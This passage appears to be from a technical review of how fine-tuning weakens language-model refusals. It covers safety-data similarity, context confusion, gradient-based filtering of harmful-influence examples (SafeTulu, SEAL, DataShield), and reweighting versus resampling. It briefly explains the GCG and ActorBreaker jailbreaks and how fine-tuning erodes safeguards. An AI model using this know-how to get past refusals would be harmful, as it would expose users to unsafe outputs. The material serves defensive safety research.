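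Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when safety examples resemble task examples, both rely on the same internal features, so training on the task changes the weights that produce refusals. They tracked compliance during fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. After 15 steps, it was 83.3% for the model with the most similar safety data and 78.0% for the one with the least similar. The difference supports their explanation only weakly.

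The two findings may be compatible because the safety data enters at different times. In Hsiung and colleagues' main experiment, overlap with the task made the refusals more vulnerable to change, and the later run had no safety data to correct that change. In a single mixture, safety examples that share features with the task can correct those features while the task is changing them. This explanation is an inference because neither group varied both similarity and timing. The groups also used different kinds of similarity, since one matched the format of the text and Hsiung and colleagues compared activations.

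A developer who controls the whole mixture therefore has reason to write some safety examples in the same formats as the main sources of capability data. If other people will later fine-tune the model without safety data, the developer should also include safety examples that differ from the tasks those people are likely to train on.

Format matching does not always help. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on code, harmful compliance was 81.9% without safety data, 80.7% with random Aegis examples and 83.3% with examples rewritten to match the task. DataRx lowered it to 68.3%.

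### When general safety data misses the problem

Capability data can also cause harm that ordinary refusals do not address. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on behaviour that was acceptable in its own context. One set of 1,000 examples recommended keeping and sharing research data. The models then gave similar advice about private data, such as the records of a mobile app's users, an effect the researchers call context confusion. The share of answers to these privacy questions that another language model judged misaligned rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

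Training on data about selective breeding of farm animals had a larger effect on answers to questions about gender equality. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

Bakman and colleagues tried to prevent the privacy problem by adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 research examples. Even 4,000 of these did not reliably reduce misaligned answers, and adding more brought no steady improvement. The 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues did not solve the problem either. But about 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate of misaligned answers back to roughly its original level.

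The explanation is that the models represent questions about research data and private data similarly. The two kinds of question had very similar activations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When Bakman and colleagues added the average shift from the research-data questions to the original model's activations on private-data questions, the model gave more misaligned answers. When they reduced the overlap between the two kinds of question during training, context confusion fell in most cases.

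The approximation used earlier for a whole run shows why quantity cannot make up for poor coverage. Let C be the number of capability examples, S the number of general safety examples and K the number of examples from the affected context, such as privacy. Let g_c, gₛ and g_k be their gradients, and L_k the loss on good answers in the affected context. With learning rate η, E epochs and batches of B examples,

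change in L_k ≈ −(ηE/B) ( C g_c·g_k + S gₛ·g_k + K |g_k|² )

Context confusion means that g_c·g_k is negative. If general refusals use different features from privacy advice, gₛ·g_k is close to zero, and quadrupling S adds almost nothing. gₛ may also be small because a chat model already handles many of those requests safely. But examples from the affected context contribute through |g_k|², which is always positive. If all the gradients had the same length, 50 such examples would offset 1,000 capability examples whose gradients had a cosine of −0.05 with g_k.

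The figure of 50 may be too low for real use, because Bakman and colleagues took their training and test questions from the same generated set of privacy questions, which made the two unusually alike. A broader set might also work if its responses taught when a behaviour is appropriate. The ethical-advice results don't settle this, because the general data consisted of ordinary safe answers, so such responses would still need to be tested against context confusion.

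DataRx would probably miss these examples if it scored them before fine-tuning, because the original models answered nearly all the privacy questions well. A developer could instead fine-tune briefly on the capability data alone and look for failures in the resulting model. General safety tests are unlikely to find these failures, since scores on three broader tests barely changed in Bakman and colleagues' experiments.

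A more promising way to search is to start with the behaviour that each capability source reinforces. One question in Dolly, for example, is which of several vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Bakman and colleagues turned this into a question about which job applicants to avoid, with choices such as "older applicant" and "disabled applicant". Training on 391 Dolly examples that involved choosing between options increased misaligned answers to such questions more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did. A developer can write similar questions for each large source, add those the trial model fails to the training data with good answers, and keep some of the questions out of training for the final test.

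## Finding capability examples that weaken safety

Some capability examples weaken a model's refusals much more than others, even when they all look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced much of the damage to a small part of the data, which content filters struggle to detect. A developer can therefore try to protect refusals by removing those examples as well as by adding safety data.

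Adding safety examples and removing capability examples that weaken safety can have similar effects. In the earlier approximation for a whole run with S safety examples, the safety loss falls in proportion to S|gₛ|² + Σ gₛ·gᵢ, where the sum runs over the capability examples. Adding safety examples increases the first term, and removing capability examples with a negative gₛ·gᵢ increases the second.

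### Scoring an example by its gradient

Gradient attribution estimates how training on one example changes the probability of a chosen output, here an unsafe response. Let gₓ and gᵤ be the loss gradients on the training example and the unsafe response. By the earlier single-step formula, training on the example with learning rate η changes the loss on the unsafe response by about −η gₓ·gᵤ. If the inner product is positive, training on the example makes the unsafe response more likely.

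Suppose a model has only two parameters, gᵤ is (3, 1) and η is 0.01.

| Training example | Gradient | Inner product | Change in unsafe loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 7 | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| B | (−1, 2) | −1 | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| C | (6, −9) | 9 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

Training on A makes the unsafe response about 7% more likely, and training on B makes it about 1% less likely. C has the highest inner product only because its gradient is long; most of that gradient points in other directions. The cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, ranks A first. A developer can therefore end up removing different examples depending on which score they use.

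A fuller method, the influence function, estimates the effect of leaving an example out of the whole training run. It computes gᵤᵀH⁻¹gₓ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) approximates H by GᵀG + λI, where each row of G is the gradient of one training example and λ is a small constant. The inverse of this matrix gives less weight to gradient directions that many training examples share.

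Full gradients are too large to store for a big dataset. A single layer with 1,024 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 3.1 million gradient entries for every example. Reddy and colleagues simplified LoRIF into a cheaper method:

1. Multiply each layer's gradient matrix on both sides by fixed random matrices, which shrinks it to 32 × 32. This preserves inner products on average. The software applies the random matrices to the layer's inputs and output gradients separately, so it never builds the full matrix.
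2. Approximate the small matrix by uvᵀ, where u and v have 32 numbers each. This reduces 1,024 numbers to 64.
3. Compare two examples by computing (u·u′)(v·v′) for each layer and adding up the results.
4. Use only the last four of the network's transformer blocks, the repeated units that it is built from. The backward pass can then stop early, which removes most of the computing time.
5. Leave out H.

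With Qwen 3 0.6B as the scoring model, this took 61 minutes for all 939,343 Tülu 3 examples on eight H100 processors.

Reddy and colleagues argue that they don't need H because they use the scores only to rank examples. But H gives different weights to different directions, so leaving it out can change the ranking as well as the scores. They chose the four-block setting by testing, on mathematics data, whether the scores predicted which problems a model would newly solve after training. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.684, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. That is a modest signal, and the test didn't measure how well the method finds examples that weaken safety.

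### SafeTulu

To build SafeTulu, Reddy and colleagues compared every Tülu 3 example with 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. They grouped the unsafe responses into clusters, scored each training example against its closest cluster and removed the 20% with the highest scores, about 188,000 examples. For comparison, they made one version of the dataset by removing a random 20% and another by removing the 20% that a Qwen 3 8B judge rated least safe based on the text. They trained four models on each version, with three runs per model.

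They tested the models with two jailbreaks. GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and optimises the string to make the model comply. ActorBreaker spreads the request over a conversation that begins with harmless questions about related people or organisations. The table gives attack success rates with standard errors across the three runs.

| Attack and model | All of Tülu 3 | Random removal | Judge | SafeTulu |
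|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% ± 0.7 | 52.0% ± 2.1 | 47.3% ± 1.2 | 37.0% ± 1.5 |
| GCG, Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 40.0% ± 0.6 | 39.0% ± 1.6 | 30.3% ± 0.3 |
| GCG, Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% ± 0.3 | 48.0% ± 1.0 | 46.3% ± 2.3 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |
| GCG, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% ± 0.3 | 9.7% ± 0.7 | 8.7% ± 0.7 | 7.0% ± 0.6 |
| ActorBreaker, Qwen 3 1.7B | 43.0% ± 4.4 | 41.7% ± 2.7 | 39.7% ± 0.9 | 36.3% ± 1.2 |
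| ActorBreaker, Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7% ± 0.7 | 43.3% ± 2.0 | 41.7% ± 0.3 | 39.7% ± 0.3 |
| ActorBreaker, Olmo 2 1B | 47.0% ± 1.2 | 46.0% ± 0.6 | 45.7% ± 0.3 | 43.3% ± 1.2 |
| ActorBreaker, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% ± 1.5 | 43.7% ± 1.2 | 43.3% ± 1.5 | 37.7% ± 2.3 |

Reddy and colleagues report that SafeTulu reduces GCG's success by "up to 22%". This is the relative reduction on Qwen, where success fell by 10.7 percentage points. The relative reduction was larger on Llama 3.1 8B, at 40%, but random removal and the judge also helped there, and SafeTulu was only 1.7 points better than the judge.

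The gains on ActorBreaker are weaker. Attack success was lower with SafeTulu than with the full dataset on all four models, but the difference is within the error for Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B and borderline for Olmo. It is clear only for Llama 3.2 1B, where it is three points.

Removing a fifth of the data lowered no model's score by more than one point across six tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, code and medicine. Qwen's scores rose, in one case from 37.2 to 46.1, but removing data at random raised that score to 45.2, so little of the gain came from the filter's choice of examples. Over-refusal stayed high, with models refusing 51% to 67% of the harmless test prompts, but it did not consistently rise or fall.

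With the gradient method, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.2 1B fell to 33.7% when 10% of the data was removed and 30.3% when 20% was removed, but rose to 39.0% at 40%. The judge's lowest success rate was 35.0%, with 10% removed, which is within the error of the gradient method's result at that amount. Gradients therefore had a clear advantage only when Reddy and colleagues removed more data.

The filter also removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, the two largest safety sources in Tülu 3. Their combined share of the examples fell from 10.6% to about 8%, yet the attacks still succeeded less often. One likely reason for the removals is that text about a harmful subject, even a refusal, produces gradients similar to those of unsafe responses. This could also explain why removing 40% of the data backfired. Exempting safety data from the filter might work better, but Reddy and colleagues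 did not test this.

### Which capability examples the filters flag

The judge removed 15% to 16% of each of three mathematics sets, while the gradient filter removed between 8% and 19%. In the set it removed least from, the filter was 1.7 times as likely as average to remove solutions that included a failed run of Python code. Elsewhere it tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic word problems, and to keep calculus and algebra. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they did not test this by removing one kind of example at a time and retraining.

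The scores also agree only partly with Tülu 3's own ablations. In those ablations, removing all the WildChat conversations raised the safety average, but the gradient filter removed 18.7% of WildChat, slightly less than the 20% it removed overall.

Other filters flag different kinds of data. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores examples by how far their responses shift the model's activations from refusal towards compliance. In the Dolly instructions, high-scoring examples tended to be long answers to open-ended questions, while classification tasks and questions about a supplied text mostly scored low.

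Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same dataset. They ranked examples by gradient length, ignoring direction, and found that many of the longest gradients came from classification and other tasks with short answers. After training on 3,000 Dolly examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 15.1% of harmful requests when the examples had the longest gradients, 9.8% when they were chosen at random and 4.9% when their gradients were close to the median length.

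Long, open-ended answers might weaken safety by encouraging compliance, while very short ones might weaken it by pulling the model far from the way it normally responds. A model trained on short answers may also give harmful replies that are too brief for a judge to count as harmful, which would make the short-answer data look safer than it is. A developer therefore shouldn't delete a whole category of data just because one method flags it.

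### SEAL's two-level optimisation

Gradient attribution scores each example against a fixed model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, instead learn which examples to keep from their effect on a safety set during training. Each of the N fine-tuning examples zᵢ has a weight σᵢ, which depends on adjustable numbers ω. SEAL looks for the ω that minimises

(1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(θ*(ω); sⱼ)

where s₁ to s_M are the safe examples, ℓ is the loss and θ*(ω) is the model that results from fine-tuning with those weights:

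θ*(ω) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

The inner level trains the model, and the outer level adjusts the data weights so that the trained model does well on the safe examples. Retraining the model after every change to these weights would be far too slow, so SEAL updates both levels together.

1. Train one model on the safe examples and the weighted fine-tuning data.
2. Train a second model on the weighted fine-tuning data alone.
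3. Compare the two models' losses on a fine-tuning example. If the loss is 1.5 in the first model and 1.1 in the second, learning the safe data has made that example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. If the first model has the lower loss, SEAL raises the weight.
4. After training, keep the examples with the highest weights, usually 80% of them, and fine-tune the original model on those.

Shen and colleagues left out the second model in most of their experiments to save memory, assuming that it would fit every example almost perfectly. Each example's weight then falls in proportion to the first model's loss on it. This may penalise difficult examples as well as those that conflict with safety.

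The main experiments used a dataset of 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe examples. GPT-4 compared each model's responses to harmful requests with those of a model trained on all the data. On Llama 3 8B, it rated the SEAL model's response better in 69.3% of cases, compared with 56.3% for random removal and 64.5% for keeping all the data and adding 2% to 3% safety examples. Combining SEAL with the added safety examples gave 77.3%. On Merlinite-7B, SEAL scored 61.5% and adding safety examples scored 62.9%. Removing data can therefore work about as well as adding a small safety set when a fifth of the data is potentially unsafe.

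The result was much weaker on harmless data. With Llama 2 7B and 90% of the examples kept, GPT-4 preferred the SEAL model's responses to harmful requests 52.6% of the time, slightly below the 53.5% for random removal.

SEAL also takes a lot of compute. Training the weights took 14 to 20 hours, while ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset took 16 hours. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SEAL took 40 hours on two processors to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples, while DataShield took half an hour on one.

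Another weakness is that SEAL can concentrate the weight on a few examples. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* reports that the top 5% of examples held 42% of the total weight on SEAL's own dataset. The remaining weights were so close to zero that their order meant little, but SEAL uses that order to choose which fifth of the examples to remove. Adding a penalty for uneven weights reduced the top 5%'s share to 13%.

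### How much of the benefit comes from selection

The medical experiments also show why filtering methods need to be compared with random removal. The candidate pool had 25,000 answers, a fifth of them deliberately high-risk, and each method kept 80% of the pool.

| Safe responses to patients' questions | All data | Random removal | SEAL | SEAL with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
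| Qwen3 8B | 79.8% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 85.6% |

Random removal achieved about 70% to 75% of SEAL's gain. It could lower the proportion of risky answers in the data only by chance, so it probably helped because a smaller dataset meant fewer training steps and less forgetting. Shen and colleagues saw a stronger version of this effect on Merlinite. When they kept 20% of the data, random removal improved safety by 15.2 points and SEAL by 14.2 to 14.5.

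Random removal did not help the three smallest models trained on Tülu 3. That mixture contains its own safety data, so removing examples at random also removes refusals.

Zhang and colleagues did not include random removal when they tested filters at 20%, so part of the benefit they report may come from shorter training. Even with that advantage, filtering did not restore the original model's safety. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 11.0% of direct harmful requests before fine-tuning and 61.8% after training on 10,000 Alpaca examples. Filtering with SEAL reduced this to 42.5%, and filtering with DataShield to 32.5%. Guo and colleagues similarly found that even the Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety weakened refusals. When harmless data weakens safety this much, a developer will probably need safety data as well as a filter.

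### Whether scores transfer between models

Scoring takes much less compute if a small model can choose the data for a large one. SafeTulu provides evidence that it can, since scores from a model with 0.6 billion parameters helped models from three families, including one with 8 billion. Shen and colleagues also trained SEAL's weights on Phi-3-Mini and used the selected data to fine-tune Merlinite. With 80% of the data kept, safety improved by 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 when data was removed at random.

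Reddy and colleagues found much less reliable transfer in a harder test. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They tested whether insecure code had gradients closer to those of the harmful answers than secure code did. The AUC is the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

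| Scoring model | Harmful answers from the same model | Harmful answers from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, after insecure code | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen 32B, after insecure code | 0.604 | 0.247 |

Using Mistral's answers with Qwen's gradients reversed the ranking, so a filter would have removed mostly secure code. Before any training on insecure code, the models also separated secure from insecure code poorly, with AUCs of 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. So a filter that scores data before training could miss this kind of harm.

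Evidence from pretraining is more encouraging but does not involve safety. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets. The choice of dataset affected test loss similarly in models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, although the smaller models used 1/175 of the computation. Models with 40 million parameters predicted the larger models' results less reliably on two of the six tests.

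Before removing anything, a developer can check whether the small model's scores carry over to the model to be trained by scoring a few thousand capability examples with both. If the scores were unrelated, about 20% of one model's top fifth would also be in the other's. An overlap well above that makes the small model's scores more credible, but only a training run can show whether removing the top-scoring examples improves safety. That run needs a control with the same number of capability examples removed at random, the same safety data and the same number of training steps.

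## Reweighting and resampling the safety data

A developer who has chosen the safety examples can still change how much they influence training. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each safety example by a factor w but leaves the sampling rate unchanged. Resampling draws the safety examples w times as often, or draws capability examples less often. Both methods change the average training step in the same way, but individual steps vary more with reweighting. Neither method has much effect once the model fits the safety examples almost perfectly.

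### Equal averages and unequal batches

Let the mixture contain S safety examples and C capability examples, with average gradients gₛ and g_c, and suppose that every example has equal influence before weighting. For one example drawn at random, the expected gradients are:

Weight of w: (wS gₛ + C g_c) / (S + C)

w copies: (wS gₛ + C g_c) / (wS + C)

The numerators are identical, so the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. In the running example of 1,000 refusals and 99,000 capability examples, a factor of 10 gives the refusals 9.2% of the loss weight with either method. The weighted gradient is 1.09 times as long, which a slightly lower learning rate would cancel. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove this equivalence in *Upsample or Upweight?* for training steps that use the whole dataset.

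Real training uses small batches, and here the methods differ. For random batches of 64, the running example gives:

| | Weight of 10 | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of safety examples in a batch | 0.64 | 5.9 |
| Batches with no safety example | 53% | 0.2% |
| Average total weight of safety examples in a batch | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Standard deviation of that weight | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Steps per epoch | 1,563 | 1,703 |

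With weighting, more than half of the training steps use only capability data, while a batch that happens to contain two refusals gives them 24% of its weight. Copying the safety examples instead puts some safety data in nearly every step. This increases the number of steps by 9% but the number of trained tokens by only about 0.9%, because refusals are short.

Two common features of training code can weaken the extra weight on safety examples without any visible error. Some code divides each batch's loss by the sum of the weights in that batch. Batches with more refusals then have a larger divisor, which lowers the average safety share of the loss weight from 9.2% to 8.2%. Dividing by a fixed number avoids this. Many runs also clip the gradient, shortening it whenever its length exceeds a limit. Batches with heavily weighted refusals are more likely to exceed the limit, so clipping may remove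 part of the extra weight. Logging how often clipping occurs in batches with and without safety data reveals this problem.

### Stability at a given learning rate

*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) analyses the effect of this extra variation. Let f be a group's share of the data and a the share the developer wants it to have, so its weight is a/f. The variance of the gradient contains a term for each group, proportional to a with resampling and to a²/f with reweighting. For the refusals in the running example, these factors are 0.092 and 0.84, a ninefold difference.

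Their simplest example has a single parameter θ and two groups of data that pull θ towards different minima. Near the second group's minimum, only that group produces a gradient, and the gradient equals the distance from the minimum. The calculation below uses learning rate η and one example per step.

1. With resampling, a step uses the second group with probability a and multiplies the distance by 1 − η. Otherwise the distance stays the same.
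2. The squared distance therefore changes on average by a factor of a(1 − η)² + (1 − a) = 1 − 2aη + aη². This is below 1 if η is less than 2.
3. With reweighting, a step uses the second group with probability f and multiplies the distance by 1 − ηa/f.
4. The average factor is now 1 − 2aη + a²η²/f, which is below 1 only if η is less than 2f/a.

A weight of a/f thus divides the largest stable learning rate by a/f. An and colleagues give an example with a learning rate of 0.5 and a group that makes up 10% of the data but should count for 60%. This learning rate is above the limit of 0.33 for reweighting, so the squared distance grows by 30% per step on average. The weighted run starts close to the better minimum and ends at the worse one, while the resampled run stays close to the better one.

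The difference is smaller in larger batches, which average out some of the variation. For the running example's shares and a batch size of one, the highest stable learning rate is 9.2 times higher when safety examples are copied than when they are weighted. For batches of 64, it is only 2.2 times higher. A fine-tuning run may also use a learning rate low enough to stay within both limits, and weighting would then make the steps noisier without making training unstable.

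An and colleagues trained a small network on real data to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account. About one in nine did. The area under the curve, averaged over ten runs, was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.952 with resampling. This supports resampling, but the network was far smaller than a language model.

### Tests on language data

Li and colleagues trained language models on very uneven data, which makes their experiments closer to a safety mixture. One translation model learned from 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs, so Romanian made up 1.1% of the data. They resampled with a temperature τ, drawing each language with a probability proportional to the size of its dataset raised to the power 1/τ. A temperature of 1 keeps the original shares, while a temperature of 2 raises Romanian to 9.4%, almost the same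 change as copying the refusals ten times in the running example. A temperature of 5 raises it to 29%.

Resampling lowered the Romanian validation loss faster than the equivalent weights at every temperature, and the difference grew with the temperature. The variance of the gradient's length between batches was 0.62 with resampling and 2.25 with weights. Both methods reached the same validation loss given enough training, so resampling's faster progress matters most in a short run.

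Resampling also led to overfitting sooner. With French as the larger language, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had converged on French. This happened at sampling temperatures of 3 and 5, where Romanian made up about 20% and 30% of the draws. Stopping early would have left French undertrained.

Li and colleagues' method, Cooldown, uses a sampling temperature of 5 for the first half of training and then returns to 1. In a model that translated into eight languages, this raised the smallest languages' average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) by 3.1 points compared with proportional sampling, while the largest languages lost 0.2 points. A constant temperature of 5 did about as well on the smaller languages but 1.5 points worse on the largest. This schedule poses a particular risk for safety data because it reduces the share of refusals in the later steps,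 when capability data may still be weakening refusal behaviour.

Resampling can also shift performance between skills with little change in the average. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models*, compared proportional sampling with sampling at a temperature of 3 on a mixture of mathematics, law, medicine and general instructions. The higher temperature raised medicine from about 5% of the draws to 17% and lowered mathematics from 59% to 37%. The average over six tests changed by less than 0.2 points on each of three models. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 58.5 to 50.4, while one medical test rose from 51.1 to 55.2 and one law test from 28.5 to 35.8. A developer who repeats safety data should therefore check each capability separately. The loss in capability should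 be much smaller in the running example, where ten copies of the safety data reduce capability data only from 99% to 91% of the draws.

### Why weights fade when the model fits the data

The equivalence of the two methods concerns a single step. Over a long run, the effect of both can disappear. The reason is easiest to see in a classifier. The margin m of an example is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is close to e^(−m) when the margin is large, so a weight has the same effect as a shift in the margin:

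w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

An example with weight 10 and a margin of 8 adds as much loss as an unweighted example with a margin of 5.7, since log 10 is 2.3. The shift stays at 2.3 as the margins grow.

To see what this does to refusals, suppose a classifier refuses a request when R(x − b) is positive, where x measures how harmful the request is, b is the threshold for refusing, and R is the size of the parameters. It is trained on one harmful request at x = 1 and one harmless request at x = −1.

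1. The margins are R(1 − b) for the harmful request and R(1 + b) for the harmless one.
2. With weight w on the harmful request, the loss is approximately w·e^(−R(1 − b)) + e^(−R(1 + b)).
3. For a given R, this is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives b = −log w / (2R).
4. As long as the threshold lies between the two requests, increasing R lowers the loss on both, so training keeps increasing it. The threshold then moves towards 0, whatever the weight.

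With a weight of 10, the threshold is −0.23 when R is 5, −0.06 when R is 20 and −0.01 when R is 100, so a harmless look-alike at x = −0.1 is refused at first and answered later. The final threshold at 0 is the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example on each side. That solution depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. Ten exact copies add the same loss as a weight of 10, so the effect of copying fades too.

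Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the fading in real networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs and gave the two classes weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect on that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, about the same as the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

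The effect of the weights took a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs on such a task, but with extreme weights the results took more than 100 epochs to settle. The weights still had an effect at ordinary lengths of training.

When Byrd and Lipton instead removed some examples of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and giving the remaining examples extra weight did not correct this. The result fits the theory, because removing examples changes where the data lies. For a safety mixture, it suggests that adding new refusal examples can have a lasting effect, whereas copying or upweighting existing ones may not.

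Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for linear classifiers. If a boundary can separate the training data perfectly, the distance between the learned direction and the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most of the order of

( log n + D(p*‖w) + M ) / ( γ* log t )

where n is the number of examples, γ* is the maximum margin and M is a limit on the size of the weights. D is the KL divergence between the weights, scaled to add up to one, and p*, which is concentrated on the examples closest to the boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change the speed of learning but not where it ends. Extra weight on the hardest examples speeds it up. Because the denominator is log t, halving the bound takes the square of the number of steps, which is consistent with the slow fading in BERT.

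Xu and colleagues also proved that weights still have an effect when no boundary can separate the data. The model must then make some errors, and the weights determine which errors add most to the loss.

### What keeps weights effective

The effect of the weights fades because the parameters can grow without limit, so anything that stops this growth preserves the effect. Early stopping and L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters, both do this. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored part of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not, because it doesn't penalise large parameters. The drawback of L2 regularisation is that a weight's influence then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

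Changing the shape of the loss also works. The weight w became a shift of log w only because the loss falls exponentially. If the loss were instead 1/m for large margins m, a weight of 10 in the two-request example would keep the harmful request's margin √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the harmless request's. The threshold would stay at −0.52 however large R became.

Another approach is to set different margins for different classes. Of the two simple ways to do this, only one has a lasting effect.

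- Subtracting a constant from the margins of safety examples has the same effect as a weight when margins are large, so it fades.
- Multiplying those margins by a constant below 1 before computing the loss does not fade. With a factor of 0.5, the harmful request needs twice the margin of the harmless one to reach the same loss, and the threshold tends to −⅓.

*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) cites earlier theoretical work in which a loss that rescales the scores for each class succeeded in models where ordinary weights had no effect. This loss would have to be adapted somewhat for refusals, because a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every position. A threshold that stays closer to harmless requests would also cause lasting over-refusal.

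### The best weight in last-layer retraining

Stromberg and colleagues studied the case in between, where the model is large but can't fit the data perfectly. They kept a trained network fixed and retrained only its last layer on two classes of unequal size. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and let δ be the number of input features divided by the number of examples. The usual weight for the rare class is π₋/π₊. For classes with a bell-shaped distribution and a squared loss, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is instead

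ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ / (2π₊ − δ)

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and δ is 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. The gap between the two grows as data becomes scarcer. A finite weight can equalise the errors only if δ is below 2π₊, which means the number of features must be less than twice the number of rare examples.

Their formulas also allow a comparison with downsampling, which discards examples from the more common class until the classes are equal in size. In this example, with class centres at a distance of 2 from the midpoint, the error rate in each class is 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% with downsampling. Downsampling leaves fewer examples for estimating the same number of parameters.

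This result is compatible with Byrd and Lipton's. Removing common examples changes the outcome even when the model can fit all the data, but weighting makes better use of the data when it can't. A model can't fit all its capability data in a single pass, so discarding mathematics and code to raise the safety share would waste useful examples, unless the discarded data weakens safety or adds little.

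The formula is a poor guide to choosing a safety weight because it aims for equal error rates in two classes, which is not the goal of a fine-tuning mixture, and it applies to a single layer. The number of features is also hard to define. On two image datasets, Stromberg and colleagues found that only two or three combinations of features accounted for 99% of the variation, so they used those numbers as the feature count instead of the full size of the layer. With only 20 retraining examples, the corrected weight then gave a much better result for the worse-off class than the usual weight did.

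### Rare data under Adam

The choice of optimiser also affects how fast a model learns from rare examples. Most developers train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows why this helps models learn rare tokens.

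In their simplest example, each class k has its own parameter and makes up a share πₖ of the data. Plain gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − απₖ at each step. With α = 1, a class with a 1% share still has 37% of its original error after 100 steps, while a class with a 50% share has almost none after 10. Raising the learning rate to help the rare class would make training unstable for the common one. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient. The share πₖ changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, so all classes improve at the same speed.

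Kunstner and colleagues found the same difference when they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency. The difference remained in smaller models when each step used the whole dataset, so it did not come from rare classes missing from some batches. Giving rare classes more weight improved gradient descent.

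The classes in these experiments were tokens, not kinds of example, so the results don't show that Adam also protects rare refusals. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately. If a parameter matters mainly for refusals, such as one that raises the probability of a word common only in refusals, Adam will enlarge its small gradient. But most parameters also matter for capability data. If capability examples make up 99% of the mixture and push such a parameter one way, and refusals make up 1% and each push it equally hard the other way, the combined gradient follows the capability data, and Adam enlarges that gradient.

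With Adam, weighting safety examples also has a different effect from copying them. Suppose that only safety examples move a certain parameter and that each pushes it equally hard. The average step is then roughly proportional to the average number of safety examples in a batch divided by the root mean square of that number. A weight of 10 multiplies both the gradient and Adam's running estimate of its size by 10, so the weight cancels and the step does not change. In the running example, ten copies of each safety example raise the ratio from 0.63 to 0.93 because nearly every batch now contains safety examples, and the step grows by about half. A weight still matters for parameters shared with capability data, where it changes which data has more influence. This is a calculation from Adam's formula, not an experimental result.

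### Memorised refusals and unfinished capability data

A fine-tuning mixture falls between the cases that the theory covers. The capability data is usually large, and the model trains on it only once or a few times, so it never fits the data perfectly and weights should continue to matter. In an earlier example that supports this, doubling the weight of mathematics during pretraining raised the GSM8K score by 11 points. The safety set is often small, and a model that trains on it many times may soon fit it almost exactly.

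Extending the earlier calculation for opposing gradients shows how the two halves interact. Suppose that capability data steadily pushes against refusals. With a weight of w, the safety gradient stops falling when

|gₛ| = k · C/(wS) · |g_c|

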